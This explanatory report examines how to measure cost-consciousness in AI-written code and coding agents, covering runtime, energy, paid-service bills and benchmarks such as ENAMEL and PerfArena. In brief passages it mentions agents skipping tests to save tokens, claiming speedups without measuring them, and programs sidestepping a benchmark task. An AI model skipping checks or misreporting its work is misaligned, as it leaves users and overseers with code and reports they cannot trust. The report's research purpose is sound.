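# Measuring whether AI-written code and coding agents are careful about cost

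## What caring about cost means and what a measure of it must show

Cost-consciousness is the tendency to consider what one's code and one's own work will cost someone, and to spend more only where it brings a benefit. Employers have long wanted it in programmers. It has become relevant to language models too, because they write a growing share of the software that companies run. These models are programs that have learned patterns from a very large body of text and code and that produce new text piece by piece.

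Suppose someone asks for code that lists every e-mail address appearing more than once in a file of customers' addresses. One correct answer is a single line of Python that counts how often each address occurs in the whole list and keeps those with a count above one. Another correct answer takes five or six lines. It goes through the list once and keeps a running tally in a dictionary, a structure that finds an entry without searching through all the others. On a file of 200,000 addresses, the one-line version makes 200,000 × 200,000 = 40 billion comparisons. At 50 million comparisons a second, that takes 800 seconds, a little over thirteen minutes. The longer version updates its tally 200,000 times and finishes in well under a second.

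### Three bills from one request

Whoever runs the code pays for processor time, memory, energy and paid services every time it executes. If the job runs hourly, the one-line version occupies a processor for 24 × 800 = 19,200 seconds a day, more than five hours. *EffiPair* (2026), which describes a method for speeding up generated code, starts from the same observation that two programs can do the same thing and look much alike, yet differ widely in what they cost to run.

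Whoever maintains the code spends working hours reading, testing, fixing and updating it. If the model had loaded a large data-analysis package to find the duplicates, someone would have to keep that package up to date for as long as the job exists. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) point out in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* that most of a program's lifetime cost comes from maintenance.

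Producing the code also costs money. A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, reading files, editing them and running commands until it determines that the task is done. The harness is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. It also carries out the agent's tool calls, which are requests to run a command, read a file or use a service. Model providers charge for the tokens a model reads and writes. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word. The session cost is what the provider bills for the agent's work on a task.

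An agent that reads half the company's code before writing six lines costs much more than one that opens a single file and writes the same six lines. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied eight models on 500 real software issues and found that the text the models read drives the cost more than the text they write, since every round sends the whole conversation so far back to the model. The user pays for all of this text even if the task fails.

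Different people often pay these bills, and one can rise while another falls. An agent that uses extra tokens to time both versions of the duplicate finder raises the session cost and lowers the running cost. Whether that saves money overall depends on how often the job runs.

### Outcome, ability and disposition

A score on cost can mix three things: whether the code or the session was cheap (outcome), whether the model can write cheap code when asked (ability), and whether it does so unasked when cost matters (disposition).

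The duplicate finder shows that a good outcome, the ability to produce it and the disposition to try can occur separately. A model may write the dictionary version because most published code solves the problem that way. That code costs little to run, but on the next problem the common pattern may be the slow one, and the model will reproduce it just as readily. Another model writes the one-line version and switches to the dictionary version as soon as the user complains, so it has the ability but lacks the disposition. A third model may have the disposition but use it badly. It sees in its instructions that the job runs hourly on a large file, tries to save the user money, and splits the comparisons across eight processor cores. The user now waits about 100 seconds, but the cores together still make 40 billion comparisons, so the bill for processor time stays the same or rises slightly.

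Outcomes can improve without any change in the model. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) compared what agents spent on the same coding tasks under different specifications and found that, on some tasks, a more careful specification cut the token bill substantially. Whoever wrote the specification deserves the credit for those savings.

The clearest evidence that a model can have the ability to write efficient code without the disposition to do so unasked comes from Rekhi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Energy-Efficiency of the Code Generated by LLMs through Effective Prompting*. They gave ten models 878 programming problems with a plain prompt that didn't mention efficiency, then again with eight prompts that urged it, and measured the energy that each correct program used. One of the eight let the model answer the plain prompt and then asked for a more energy-efficient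 version. On the 537 problems that every model solved in Python under every prompt, this follow-up cut the energy use of Claude 4.5 Haiku's programs by 37%.

Other results from the experiment are harder to interpret. The same follow-up raised the energy use of GPT-OSS-120B's programs by 74%, so a request for efficiency doesn't reliably test ability either. No prompt reduced the energy use of GPT-5.6 Terra's Python programs by more than about 5%. This result is equally consistent with the model already writing efficient code by default and with it being unable to do better. Nothing in the plain prompt suggested that someone would pay to run these programs at scale, so Claude 4.5 Haiku may have ignored cost because it hardly mattered for a puzzle.

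Many benchmarks don't test whether a model's code has a desired quality when the prompt doesn't ask for it. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, makes this criticism of RACE and NoFunEval, two tests of code quality. Both name the desired quality in the prompt, so they measure how well a model follows instructions rather than how it behaves by default.

Psychologists who study work also distinguish what people can do, their maximum performance, from what they will do, their typical performance. *Working Hard and Working Smart* (Klehe and Anderson, 2007) compared the two in an experiment in which 138 students looked up product prices on two retailers' websites for an hour and a half. People show their maximum performance when they know they are being evaluated, accept an instruction to do their best, and have to keep it up only briefly. Under those conditions the students'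 effort rose. Their knowledge and skill predicted their results better than under typical conditions, and their level of effort predicted them less well.

A prompt that asks for efficient code resembles the maximum condition. To observe a disposition, a tester needs the typical condition, with no instruction to economise, no obvious sign of a test, and enough tasks to give a meaningful average. The analogy covers the design of the test but probably little else, since a model does not get bored. Repetition is needed in any case. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a single pass or failure does not establish whether a model has a capacity.

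Disposition also needs a different kind of scoring from ability. More ability does no harm, but a tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, build this into a formula. For a model whose tendency has strength θ, they take the probability of success on a task to be proportional to

σ(a(θ − L)) × σ(a(U − θ)).

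σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. L and U are the lower and upper limits of the band in which the tendency helps on that task, and a sets how sharp the band's edges are. The left-hand factor falls towards zero when the model has too little of the tendency, and the right-hand factor falls towards zero when it has too much. As U goes to infinity, the right-hand factor approaches 1, leaving the standard formula for an ability.

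Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried the formula on four tendencies, including risk aversion. Thrift was not among them, but the formula carries over to it easily. An agent that skips the tests to save tokens has gone past the upper limit, and a scale that always rates cheaper as better would reward it. The limits also shift with the task. A job that runs every hour on a large file calls for more care about running cost than a script that someone will use once and delete.

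### From a trait to a number

Nobody can directly observe a disposition such as care about cost, so researchers operationalise it by choosing a task and a metric to stand in for it. For instance, they might ask a model to write a duplicate finder, without mentioning speed, and measure the processor seconds the program uses. Construct validity is the degree to which such a measure captures what it is meant to capture. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity. They recommend, among other things, measuring the phenomenon "and only the phenomenon".

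*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gave psychology names for the two halves of that advice. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same thing, which should use methods as independent as possible. Discriminant validity is independence from measures of other things, so a test can fail by agreeing too closely with one of them.

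Their classic example is a 1930s test of social intelligence. Three of its parts were all supposed to measure social intelligence, but they correlated with one another at only .30, .23 and .31. The part on humour correlated at .48 with a test of reading comprehension, and the part on recognising mental states correlated at .47 with a vocabulary test. The parts had more in common with general mental ability than with each other, so the scores were not evidence that social intelligence is a separate trait.

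Campbell and Fiske also stress that every score reflects both the trait and the method of measuring it. Lines of code and output tokens will usually agree because both count text, so their agreement is weak evidence that either one tracks monetary cost. Agreement between a count of operations and an energy meter reading would be much stronger evidence, because the two methods differ.

Software metrics have failed in the same way as the social intelligence test. *Assessing the Construct Validity of Object-Oriented, Class-Level Code Quality Metrics* (Arif, Kuutila and Ralph, 2026) examined 63 metrics for classes, the units into which Java programmers divide their code. It used factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together. Only 24 metrics clearly reflected the property they were meant to measure, and ten grouped with a different one. One widely cited metric was meant to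 measure how well the parts of a class belong together, but it varied with the size of the class.

### Verbosity, the rival explanation

Verbosity can also be confused with carelessness about cost. It is length beyond what the task needs, in code, changes to code or accompanying text. A model that happens to avoid it will look thrifty on any measure that counts text, whether or not it responds to cost. The two are hard to separate because length does add cost: providers bill every token, and maintainers have to read every line. But models also differ in length for reasons unrelated to cost. Kadam cites research on training from human feedback in which much of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. A different training recipe could make a model terse, and it would then be terse on the duplicate finder as well, where the short answer is the expensive one.

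Findings on the length of AI-written code conflict. Improta and colleagues had models rewrite human functions from their short descriptions, and across 787,562 pairs the models' versions were roughly half as long. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found no significant difference in lines of code between AI-generated and human files. In SlopCodeBench, a test that Kadam describes, agents repeatedly extended their own programs, and their code was 2.3 times more verbose than that of 473 open-source projects. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the conflict. A one-paragraph description leaves out special cases that the human author had to handle, while a program that an agent keeps extending accumulates code it no longer needs.

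Code length also distorts measures that seem to be about something else. Once Improta and colleagues controlled for size, complexity metrics provided little information, so a better simplicity score may mean only that the function was short. If it was short because it left out error handling, the maintainer will have more work later.

A stable difference in token use between models is also not enough to show that any of them cares about cost. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same tasks. The models' relative use stayed much the same on the tasks that all of them solved and on those that all of them failed. This consistency suggests that token use is a trait of the model, but it could be a fixed habit rather than a response to cost. Distinguishing the two requires an experiment that changes the price of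 something and checks whether the model's spending changes in response.

### Four families of measure

The candidate measures fall into four families. For each, we need to know whose bill it predicts and whether it would change if only the code's length changed, for example because someone deleted the comments and shortened the variable names.

| Family | Whose bill it might predict | How length could interfere |
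|---|---|---|
| Time, memory, energy and paid services that the finished code uses | Whoever runs the code | Little: a one-line program can be the slow one |
| Whether the code closes the files, connections and machines it opens | Whoever runs the code, sometimes long afterwards | Closing things can take extra lines, so terse code may do worse |
| Packages that the code adds | Mostly whoever maintains the code | A package can shorten the code, so terse code may add more of them |
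| Tokens and tool calls that the agent uses | Whoever pays for the session | Directly: every extra word adds tokens |

Writing less can improve some of these measures and worsen others. A model that merely tends to be brief would look careful about cost because it uses few tokens, but it could look careless because it leaves files open and adds packages. Good results in all four families of measures would therefore be hard to explain by brevity alone.

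## Time, memory and energy used by the finished code

Of the four families of measure, the one covering the finished code's use of time, memory and energy is the easiest to tie to physical quantities. A clock, the operating system and a processor counter can each measure part of this use, and none of these measurements depends directly on the length of the program's text. It is harder to tell what slow code implies about the model that wrote it.

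### Taking the measurement

Testers check correctness first, because a wrong program can be very fast. *How Efficient is LLM-Generated Code?* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a quick method for checking whether a number is prime that gets a few numbers wrong. The method scored 1.25 for efficiency on random inputs, where an expert's solution scores 1, but it scored 0 on inputs that an expert had designed to expose errors.

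Testers then run each correct program repeatedly on one machine. The same code takes a slightly different time on each run, depending on what else the operating system is doing and what is already in the processor's cache. Performance engineers commonly recommend at least 30 runs, according to *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Two well-known benchmarks, EffiBench and Mercury, time each program only once.

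Latency is the time a program takes. Energy is power added up over that time, and many Intel processors have a built-in energy counter that software can read before and after a run. If the processor draws a steady 15 watts, the one-line duplicate finder uses 15 × 800 = 12,000 joules in its 800-second run. Run hourly, it uses 0.08 kilowatt-hours a day, about a cent's worth of electricity. The dictionary version uses less than 15 joules per run. For a job like the one-line version, the roughly five hours of processor time a day will usually cost more than the electricity.

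Peak memory is the most memory a program holds at any moment, and it can mislead when memory use varies. A program that holds 1,000 megabytes for one second and 100 megabytes for the next 99 has twice the peak of one that holds 500 megabytes for all 100 seconds. But when memory use is added up over time, the first program uses 10,900 megabyte-seconds and the second uses 50,000. The peak determines how large a machine the job needs, while the total matters more when many jobs share one machine. *EffiBench-X* (Qing, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) records both.

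Comparisons of efficiency make sense only between solutions to the same problem in the same programming language. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) found that the median Python solution to one problem ran about 51 times as long as the median C++ solution. If a ranking pooled the languages, a model that succeeded more often in C++ would look more efficient for that reason alone.

### Programs that run out of time

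Some programs would run for hours or never finish, so testers set a time limit and stop any program that exceeds it. They then know only that the program would have taken longer than the limit. If they record the limit as its running time, the slowest programs look faster than they are.

Qiu and colleagues built a benchmark called ENAMEL, with 142 problems, around a score that avoids this. For a correct program on inputs of a given size, the score is

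f = max(T − t, 0) / (T − t*).

Here t is the program's time on the slowest test, t* is the same figure for an expert's reference solution, and T is the time limit, which is twice the reference's slowest time. A program that matches the reference scores 1, and one that reaches the limit scores 0, however much longer it would have run.

Each problem has three levels with growing inputs, so that a middling algorithm can pass the early ones and still earn something. The program's overall score e is the weighted average (3f₁ + 3f₂ + 4f₃)/10, or 0 if the program is wrong. The model's score on a problem is then

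eff@k = E[max(e₁, …, e_k)],

the expected score of the best of k attempts. Qiu and colleagues average this over all problems. To estimate it, they generate more than k programs and average the best score over every possible group of k. If three programs score 0, 0.4 and 0.9, the best scores in the three possible pairs are 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9, so the estimate of eff@2 is 0.73.

Ignoring timeouts can reverse a ranking, as a small example shows. Suppose there are two problems with one level each, the reference takes 1 second on both, and the time limit is 2 seconds. The speed ratio in the table is the reference's time divided by the program's recorded time.

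| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Average speed ratio | Average score f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.5 s | 1.5 s | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 1.1 s | stopped at 2 s | 0.70 | 0.45 |

Model B has the higher speed ratio only because its second program is counted as finishing in 2 seconds. If that program really needed an hour, B's true average ratio would be about 0.45, well below A's. Qiu and colleagues found the same effect: GPT-4 ranked second on eff@1 but fourth on a speed ratio that used the time limit as the running time for programs that exceeded it. They tested models from 2024 and earlier, so the ranking is out of date.

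Eff@k handles timeouts well, but it does not measure how much a program costs to run. A program that takes 2.1 times as long as the reference and one that takes an hour both score 0, even though the second could cost far more. The score also depends on the chosen time limit. When Qiu and colleagues raised the limit from 1.5 to 3.5 times the reference time, GPT-4 Turbo's eff@1 rose from 0.42 to 0.54 with no change in its programs. When k is above 1, the score applies to a user who generates k programs, times them all and keeps the best.

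### PerfArena and the current models

PerfArena is a public ranking of models by the latency, peak memory and energy of their correct code. Rua and colleagues finished its first measurements in November 2026. They had 13 models from six providers write programs in seven languages: C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and TypeScript. The tasks were 99 short problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming puzzles, and ten heavy computations from the Computer Language Benchmarks Game, a collection of programs for comparing languages. Each model had one attempt at each problem in each language. Of the 9,919 attempts, 9,455 were correct.

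One call to a LeetCode solution may last only microseconds, so the test software calls it repeatedly for 1.5 seconds, discards the first 30% of that period as warm-up, and divides the remaining time by the number of calls. Rua and colleagues repeated each measurement of latency and energy seven times on one two-core Intel machine, and measured memory separately to avoid disturbing the timing. On the short problems, repeated runs of a program typically varied by 1.3%, and two latencies within 1.7% of each other counted as a tie. On the heavy problems, the typical variation was 2.8% and the threshold for a tie was 3.7%.

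GPT-6 Astra wrote the fastest code overall. On problems that Astra and another model both solved, the other model's programs took on average 1.14 to 1.61 times as long for short problems and 1.2 to 3.61 times as long for heavy ones. No other model did significantly better than Astra on any of the three measures, though Claude Opus 5.5 was statistically tied with it for speed on the short problems and ranked first in Python and PHP.

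Even Astra's programs took on average 1.73 times as long as the fastest program that any of the 13 models wrote for the same short problem and language. Some of that gap is due to chance, since the best of 13 attempts will usually beat any single one. Every model wrote at least one of the best solutions.

Memory use hardly distinguished the models on the short problems, where each won between 49% and 51% of its comparisons. The energy and latency rankings were nearly the same, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.97 on the two sets. For the short problems, this agreement is almost automatic, because Rua and colleagues calculate a call's energy as its time multiplied by the average power, and the power hardly varied. It therefore supports the speed ranking less than agreement between two independent methods would.

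Models that cost more to use did not write faster code. The table lists seven of the models, with the price of generating one correct solution and the average chance that the model's code was faster than another model's on a problem both solved.

| Model | Price, short problems | Speed wins | Price, heavy problems | Speed wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.09¢ | 46% | 0.5¢ | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.75¢ | 54% | 1.9¢ | 44% |
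| GPT-6 Astra | 1.1¢ | 62% | 3.9¢ | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.5¢ | 58% | 4.9¢ | 63% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.6¢ | 39% | 4.4¢ | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.7¢ | 49% | 18.6¢ | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.9¢ | 53% | 20.0¢ | 65% |

On the short problems, Claude Fable 5.1 was the most expensive model, at 2.6 times Astra's price per correct solution. On the heavy problems, GLM-5.3 Flash was the most expensive, at 9.3 times Astra's price, largely because it generated a huge amount of text and solved only 22 of 70 tasks. Neither wrote faster code than Astra. Price and code speed rose together on the heavy problems, but the correlation was no longer significant when the four cheapest models were excluded. A buyer can therefore get slower code by choosing a very cheap model, but doesn't get faster code by moving from Astra to a more expensive one. This fits an older result from the EvalPerf benchmark, described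 in Kadam's review, that larger models did not reliably write more efficient code.

Five correct programs were so fast that Rua and colleagues examined them by hand and removed them from the ranking. One, by Claude Opus 5.5, solved a Python task by compiling and calling C code, and ran 64 times faster than the next best solution. The other four were supposed to build large tree structures and compute checksums from them, but calculated the checksums with a formula without building the trees. Removing these four is fair in a contest about building trees. But the formula would fully satisfy a customer who only wanted the checksum, so a test of cost-consciousness should probably give credit for that kind of shortcut.

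### Code that is too quick to time

Rua and colleagues started with 1,973 LeetCode problems and found only 886 (about 45%) suitable for timing, based on how long users' accepted Python solutions had taken. They kept a problem if the median time was at least 10 milliseconds, if slow solutions (the 95th percentile) took at least 10 milliseconds longer than fast ones (the 10th), and if the times were spread widely enough to calculate those percentiles properly. Many problems, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome, fail because every sensible solution finishes almost at once. After dropping 22 problems open only to paying members, they selected the 33 in each difficulty class with the largest relative gap between slow and fast solutions.

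The gaps between models in PerfArena therefore come from problems picked to show gaps. They would probably be smaller on a random sample of programming tasks, and on much everyday code, such as a function that reads a settings file, there may be no difference to measure. Scoring such code by running time would mostly rank noise. When Rua and colleagues submitted the same program to LeetCode five times, the slowest time it reported was typically 1.26 times the fastest, and in the worst case 8.5 times. This variation is as large as many of the differences between models.

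A difference too small to measure in a single test can still cost money. Saving two microseconds per call saves 20,000 seconds of processor time over ten billion calls. Small test inputs can also hide large differences between algorithms. Le and colleagues re-examined 1,538 tasks from four efficiency benchmarks. Each task had an ordinary solution and one meant to be faster. They ran both versions 30 times, and only 94 of the "faster" solutions (6.11%) were significantly faster. They then read through 308 of the tasks with no significant difference. The code contained no meaningful improvement in 99 of them, while in the other 209 it did, but the test inputs were too light to show it. With heavier inputs, about a quarter of the pairs that had looked the same turned out to differ.

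For everyday code, a tester needs inputs of the size the program will handle in use. If the programs' running times don't differ even on those inputs, the tester should report that running time cannot rank them.

### Comparisons with human programmers

PerfArena includes no human solutions, because Rua and colleagues found no set that covered all their problems. For EffiBench-X, which does include them, Qing and colleagues collected 623 contest problems, asked 26 models to solve them in six programming languages, and compared each program with the fastest human solution they had. A correct program scores the human solution's running time divided by its own, up to a maximum of 1, and a wrong one scores 0. The best model, Qwen3-32B, averaged 62%.

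Much of what Qwen3-32B lost in its 62.2% score came from wrong answers rather than slow code, because unsolved tasks counted as zero. It solved 70.4% of the tasks and averaged 88% on those (62.2 / 70.4). Gemini 2.5 Pro solved more tasks, 79%, but its working programs were slower, so it scored only 48% overall and averaged 60% on the tasks it solved.

On peak memory, both models score about 0.95 per solved task, nearly level with the human solutions. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much less favourable results with *BEST*, a benchmark of 440 tasks. They split each task into subtasks with different time and memory limits, had experts write reference solutions that trade one for the other, and combined both kinds of efficiency in a score called dual@k. The 50 models they tested often wrote inefficient code and were especially weak at saving memory. The results probably differ because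 the tests were designed differently. On a small puzzle, the language runtime can take up most of the memory whatever the program does, whereas a program has to use memory sparingly to stay within a tight limit.

Energy comparisons have mostly favoured humans, but the result depends on whose code is used. In *Evaluating the Energy-Efficiency of the Code Generated by LLMs*, Islam, Jonnala and colleagues (2025) measured the energy use of programs by 20 models on 878 LeetCode problems, subtracting the machine's idle power and averaging five runs. DeepSeek-v3's programs used on average 1.17 times as much energy as the human solutions, and those of Grok-2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro used more than twice as much. On a few kinds of problem, model-written programs used up to about 450 times as much. The human solutions were the most efficient ones from LeetCode's discussion forum, so the models were compared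 with much better code than an average programmer would write.

Whether AI-written or human code uses less energy can also depend on the machine. Apsan, Stoico and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Energy-Efficient Code via Large-Language Models*, ran 363 Python solutions to nine problems on a server, a PC and a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap single-board computer. They compared code from six models with ordinary human solutions. The human code was 16% more energy-efficient on the server and 3% more efficient on the Raspberry Pi, but the models' code was 25% more efficient on the PC. An expert in energy-saving software also wrote solutions to four of the problems, and these were at least 17% more efficient than every model's code on every machine.

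The models in all these comparisons with humans are now old, so the gaps are weak evidence about the code current models write. The effect of the hardware is still relevant. PerfArena's figures all come from one machine, and its ranking might differ on a server with many cores.

### From slow code to lack of concern

Suppose a model keeps writing slow code. It may be indifferent to what the code costs, but several other explanations predict the same result.

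Models may write slow code because they lack the ability to write faster code. When Qiu and colleagues asked two of the models they tested for "the most efficient algorithm", the efficiency score eff@1 barely changed, going from 0.421 to 0.418 for one and from 0.408 to 0.426 for the other. On one hard problem, they named the right method in the prompt, and both models still wrote slow programs. These results are good evidence that the models of 2024 had limited ability to write efficient code.

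Other studies of prompts have had mixed results. Apsan and colleagues found that the best prompt varied with the machine. Ali, Danish and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research in *Energy-Efficient Code Generation Using Large Language Models* and found no prompting strategy that reliably saved energy. In the newer experiment by Rekhi and colleagues, the same request lowered one model's energy use and raised another's. A failed request doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill, since it may just be wrong about what saves energy.

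As in that experiment, the model may also have had no reason to think that speed mattered. Rua and colleagues describe a prompt that contained the problem, the language and the rules for input and output, but mention nothing in it about how often the program would run or who would pay. For a list of 20 addresses, the one-line duplicate finder makes 400 comparisons and finishes in about eight microseconds, so it is a sensible choice for a script that someone will use once. Slow code counts as carelessness only if the tester told the model about the workload, or at least left that information where the model would see it.

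Models may score well on contest puzzles by recalling fast solutions rather than by trying to write efficient code. These solutions are public, and Rua and colleagues consider it almost certain that the models saw them in training.

Tasks in real software projects avoid some of these problems. In each of the 498 tasks in *SWE-fficiency* (2025), an agent received a complete project and a slow workload, and had to speed up the workload without breaking the project's tests. *PerfAgent* (2026) describes the usual score as the agent's speedup divided by a human expert's. If the expert makes the workload ten times faster and the agent makes it twice as fast, the agent scores 0.2. The agents in *SWE-fficiency* averaged less than 0.23. Because they were shown the slow workload and explicitly told to speed it up, this result measures how well 2025 agents could optimize code when asked.

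Part of the shortfall may come from how agents work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent fixed 3% of 81 performance bugs, and 20% once the researchers had it time its own fix. The paper also cites a comparison of performance changes proposed to software projects, in which agents reported checking the effect in 45.7% of cases and humans in 63.6%. Whether an agent measures before claiming a saving seems to reflect its disposition more than the speed of its code does, but an agent may also measure without reporting it, or skip the check because it lacks a suitable machine.

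*SWE-NFI* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) seems to be a more direct test. It sets 188 tasks from real Python projects in which agents improve code without changing what it does. It first checks that the code still behaves as before, and 70% of the valid outputs from the best of eight agent set-ups passed. It then scores the new code against 92 automatic rules on documentation, error handling, use of libraries, coding style and program logic. On logic, no set-up matched the average human improvement. However, this comparison favours the humans, because the paper selected only changes in which the human version had raised the score.

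SWE-NFI provides some evidence about how hard code is to maintain, but almost none about how much time, memory or energy it uses. Xue and colleagues list performance among the qualities that code improvements can serve, but it is not one of the five they test, and they do not measure the revised code's resource use. As in RACE and NoFunEval, the agents are explicitly asked for the improvement, so the results do not show whether they would make it unprompted. The logic rules that Xue and colleagues give as examples limit things like nesting and the number of branches, so the slow one-line duplicate finder would pass them.

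## What the code spends on paid services and cloud machines

A program that sends every customer message to a paid language model can run up a large bill while using almost no processor time, because it mostly waits for answers and the provider charges for each call. Measuring the program's run time or its machine's energy use would miss most of that cost.

### The bill at a stated volume of use

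For this part of the running cost, the measure is the bill that the code would create at a stated volume of use V:

B(V) = Σ nᵢ(V) × pᵢ + Σ mⱼ × hⱼ × rⱼ.

Here nᵢ(V) is the number of calls the code makes to service i at that volume, and pᵢ is the price of a call. In the sum for machines, mⱼ is the number of machines of type j that the code reserves, hⱼ is how many hours it keeps them, and rⱼ is the hourly price of each one. For a language model, the price of a call is the tokens sent times the input price, plus the tokens returned times the output price.

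The volume matters because it can change which of two programs costs less. Suppose one program calls a translation service at $0.002 a call, while another does the same work on a machine that costs $0.10 an hour, or $73 for a month of 730 hours. (These prices, like those in the ticket example below, are illustrative.) At 10,000 calls a month, the service costs $20, so it is cheaper. At a million calls, it costs $2,000, while the machine still costs $73 if it can handle the load. The two options cost the same at 36,500 calls a month.

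The formula excludes the length of the program's source code but rightly includes the length of the text the program sends to a model.

### A metered stand-in for the paid service

A tester can measure this bill without paying it by replacing the service with a stand-in, a small local program that accepts the same requests and returns plausible answers. As the code runs on a realistic workload, the stand-in logs every request, counts the input and output tokens, and applies the provider's price list. For cloud machines, it multiplies the time between each machine's start and stop requests by the hourly price. With a simulated clock, the test can cover a month of use in a few seconds.

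The result depends on how closely the stand-in and the workload resemble the real ones. If every answer from the stand-in is ten words long, a program that does nothing to keep the model's answers short will look cheap, so the tester should record some real answers and replay them. If no two inputs are alike, a program that reuses earlier answers will show no savings. The stand-in should also occasionally time out or return a garbled answer, because careless retries add cost only when something goes wrong.

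Testing with a stand-in cannot show whether a cheaper model would do the job well enough, so the tester has to check that separately on a small paid sample.

### Summarising 10,000 support tickets

Suppose a company wants summaries of 10,000 support tickets. Only 6,000 of the texts are distinct, because a web form fills in many of them automatically. A helper function called `summarise` sends a list of tickets to a paid model, together with 1,500 tokens of instructions, and returns one summary per ticket. Here is one program that uses it:

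```python
summaries = {}
for ticket in tickets:
    summaries[ticket] = summarise([ticket])[0]
```

And here is another:

```python
summaries = {}
for group in batched(set(tickets), 10):
    summaries.update(zip(group, summarise(group)))
```

Both programs are three lines long. The program with `set` drops the repeated tickets and sends the rest in groups of ten, so the instructions are billed 600 times instead of 10,000. In this example, a ticket has 300 tokens and a summary has 100, and the model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

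| Version | Calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call per ticket | 10,000 | 18.0 million | 1.0 million | $115.00 |
| Repeats removed | 6,000 | 10.8 million | 0.6 million | $69.00 |
| Repeats removed, ten tickets per call | 600 | 2.7 million | 0.6 million | $28.50 |
| The same, with a model at a fifth of the price | 600 | 2.7 million | 0.6 million | $5.70 |

The longer loop costs four times as much as the grouped one, a difference of about $31,600 a year if the job runs daily. Using the cheaper model for the grouped version would widen the gap to twentyfold, provided its summaries are good enough. Grouping also needs a check for skipped tickets, because if the model skips one in the middle of a group, the code above attaches the later summaries to the wrong tickets without warning.

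Some providers charge less for text repeated at the start of successive requests (caching) and for jobs that can wait (batching). If the provider charged a tenth of the normal price for the repeated instructions, the bill for one call per ticket would fall from $115 to about $47.50, even though the code would still make 10,000 calls. Grouping the tickets would then cut the bill by only about half. A meter that counts calls but ignores these discounts would exaggerate the difference between the two versions.

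Retries can cost more than all of this. Suppose the model never answers one odd ticket in the format the program requires, and the program keeps retrying. At one call a second and 1.15 cents a call, that ticket costs about $41 an hour, or $994 a day. With a limit of three retries, it costs less than five cents.

Constantin (2026), in *Amazon's $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI's runaway costs*, relays a Financial Times report that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a job that used Claude to match author records to product listings. The job went 860% over budget, nobody noticed for five months, and it still failed. Constantin says the overspending would have been caught by batch pricing, caching, cheaper models, and routing, which sends each request to a suitable model. A financial auditing tool went over its budget by another $541,000. These are the costs of running the programs, whoever wrote them,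 so they illustrate the measure but are not evidence about AI-written code.

### How common the costly habits are

A code smell is a practice that lowers the quality of code without being an outright bug. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) catalogued nine smells in programs that call language models and built a tool that detects them in source code. The catalogue describes code written by people, although some of the recent projects they scanned probably also contain AI-written code.

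They ran the tool on 692 open-source systems and found at least one smell in 73.55% of them. That figure says little about cost. The commonest smell, in 55.06% of systems, is naming a model without fixing its exact version, which mainly makes results hard to reproduce. Three of the nine bear directly on the bill:

| Smell | Effect on the bill | Share of systems |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on output length, waiting time or retries | Long answers and repeated calls can run on | 42.05% |
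| Full-size images sent to the model | The provider charges for detail that the task does not need | 18.93% |
| Reasoning effort left at the default | The model may do more paid reasoning than the task needs | 0.87% |

The 42% is probably too low. In a hand-checked sample with 32 real cases of missing limits, the tool gave only 23 warnings, of which 18 were correct and five were false alarms. Many of the tool's errors arise because it reads one file at a time, while a project may set its limits in a different file. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, found missing limits in 38% of 200 systems, but this isn't independent confirmation because the two samples share many projects.

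A missing limit makes a large bill possible but doesn't cause one by itself, since most answers end on their own and most calls succeed. A cap on output also has to suit the task. If it is too low, it cuts summaries short and may lead to a second paid call.

None of the nine smells covers repeated identical calls, missing caches or failure to group requests. The tool would therefore give both ticket programs the same result, even though one's bill is four times the other's. Reading the code for smells can only supplement the metered stand-in.

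### Bounds from a configuration file

Many teams list the machines, databases and other cloud services they want in a file, and the provider builds what it lists. Engineers call this infrastructure as code. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses a format called CloudFormation. If a machine has a fixed hourly price, a tester can work out the cost from the type and number in the file. Services that charge per request are harder to price, because one request from a user can set off several others.

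Qiao, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024), in *Statically Inferring Usage Bounds for Infrastructure as Code*, built a tool that works out these knock-on requests without running anything. It turns the file into a graph whose arrows show which service sends requests to which. It then writes equations and inequalities for each service. For example, a queue that discards duplicates cannot pass on more messages than it receives. A solver, a program that checks whether formulas can all be true together, determines whether the user's estimates are possible.

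In a worked example, a web-address shortener receives 100 million requests a month to look up addresses, 100 million to change them and 100 million to delete them. Each request reads the database once, which makes 300 million reads a month. The developer had entered 3 million, and the tool rejected the estimate. A budget based on that estimate would have put the cost of reads at a hundredth of the true figure.

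The tool took about half a second per file on 1,062 real configurations. Qiao and colleagues had no real usage estimates to test it against, so its practical value is less well established than its speed. It handles 12 types of AWS service and calculates bounds on usage rather than price, so users have to apply the price list themselves.

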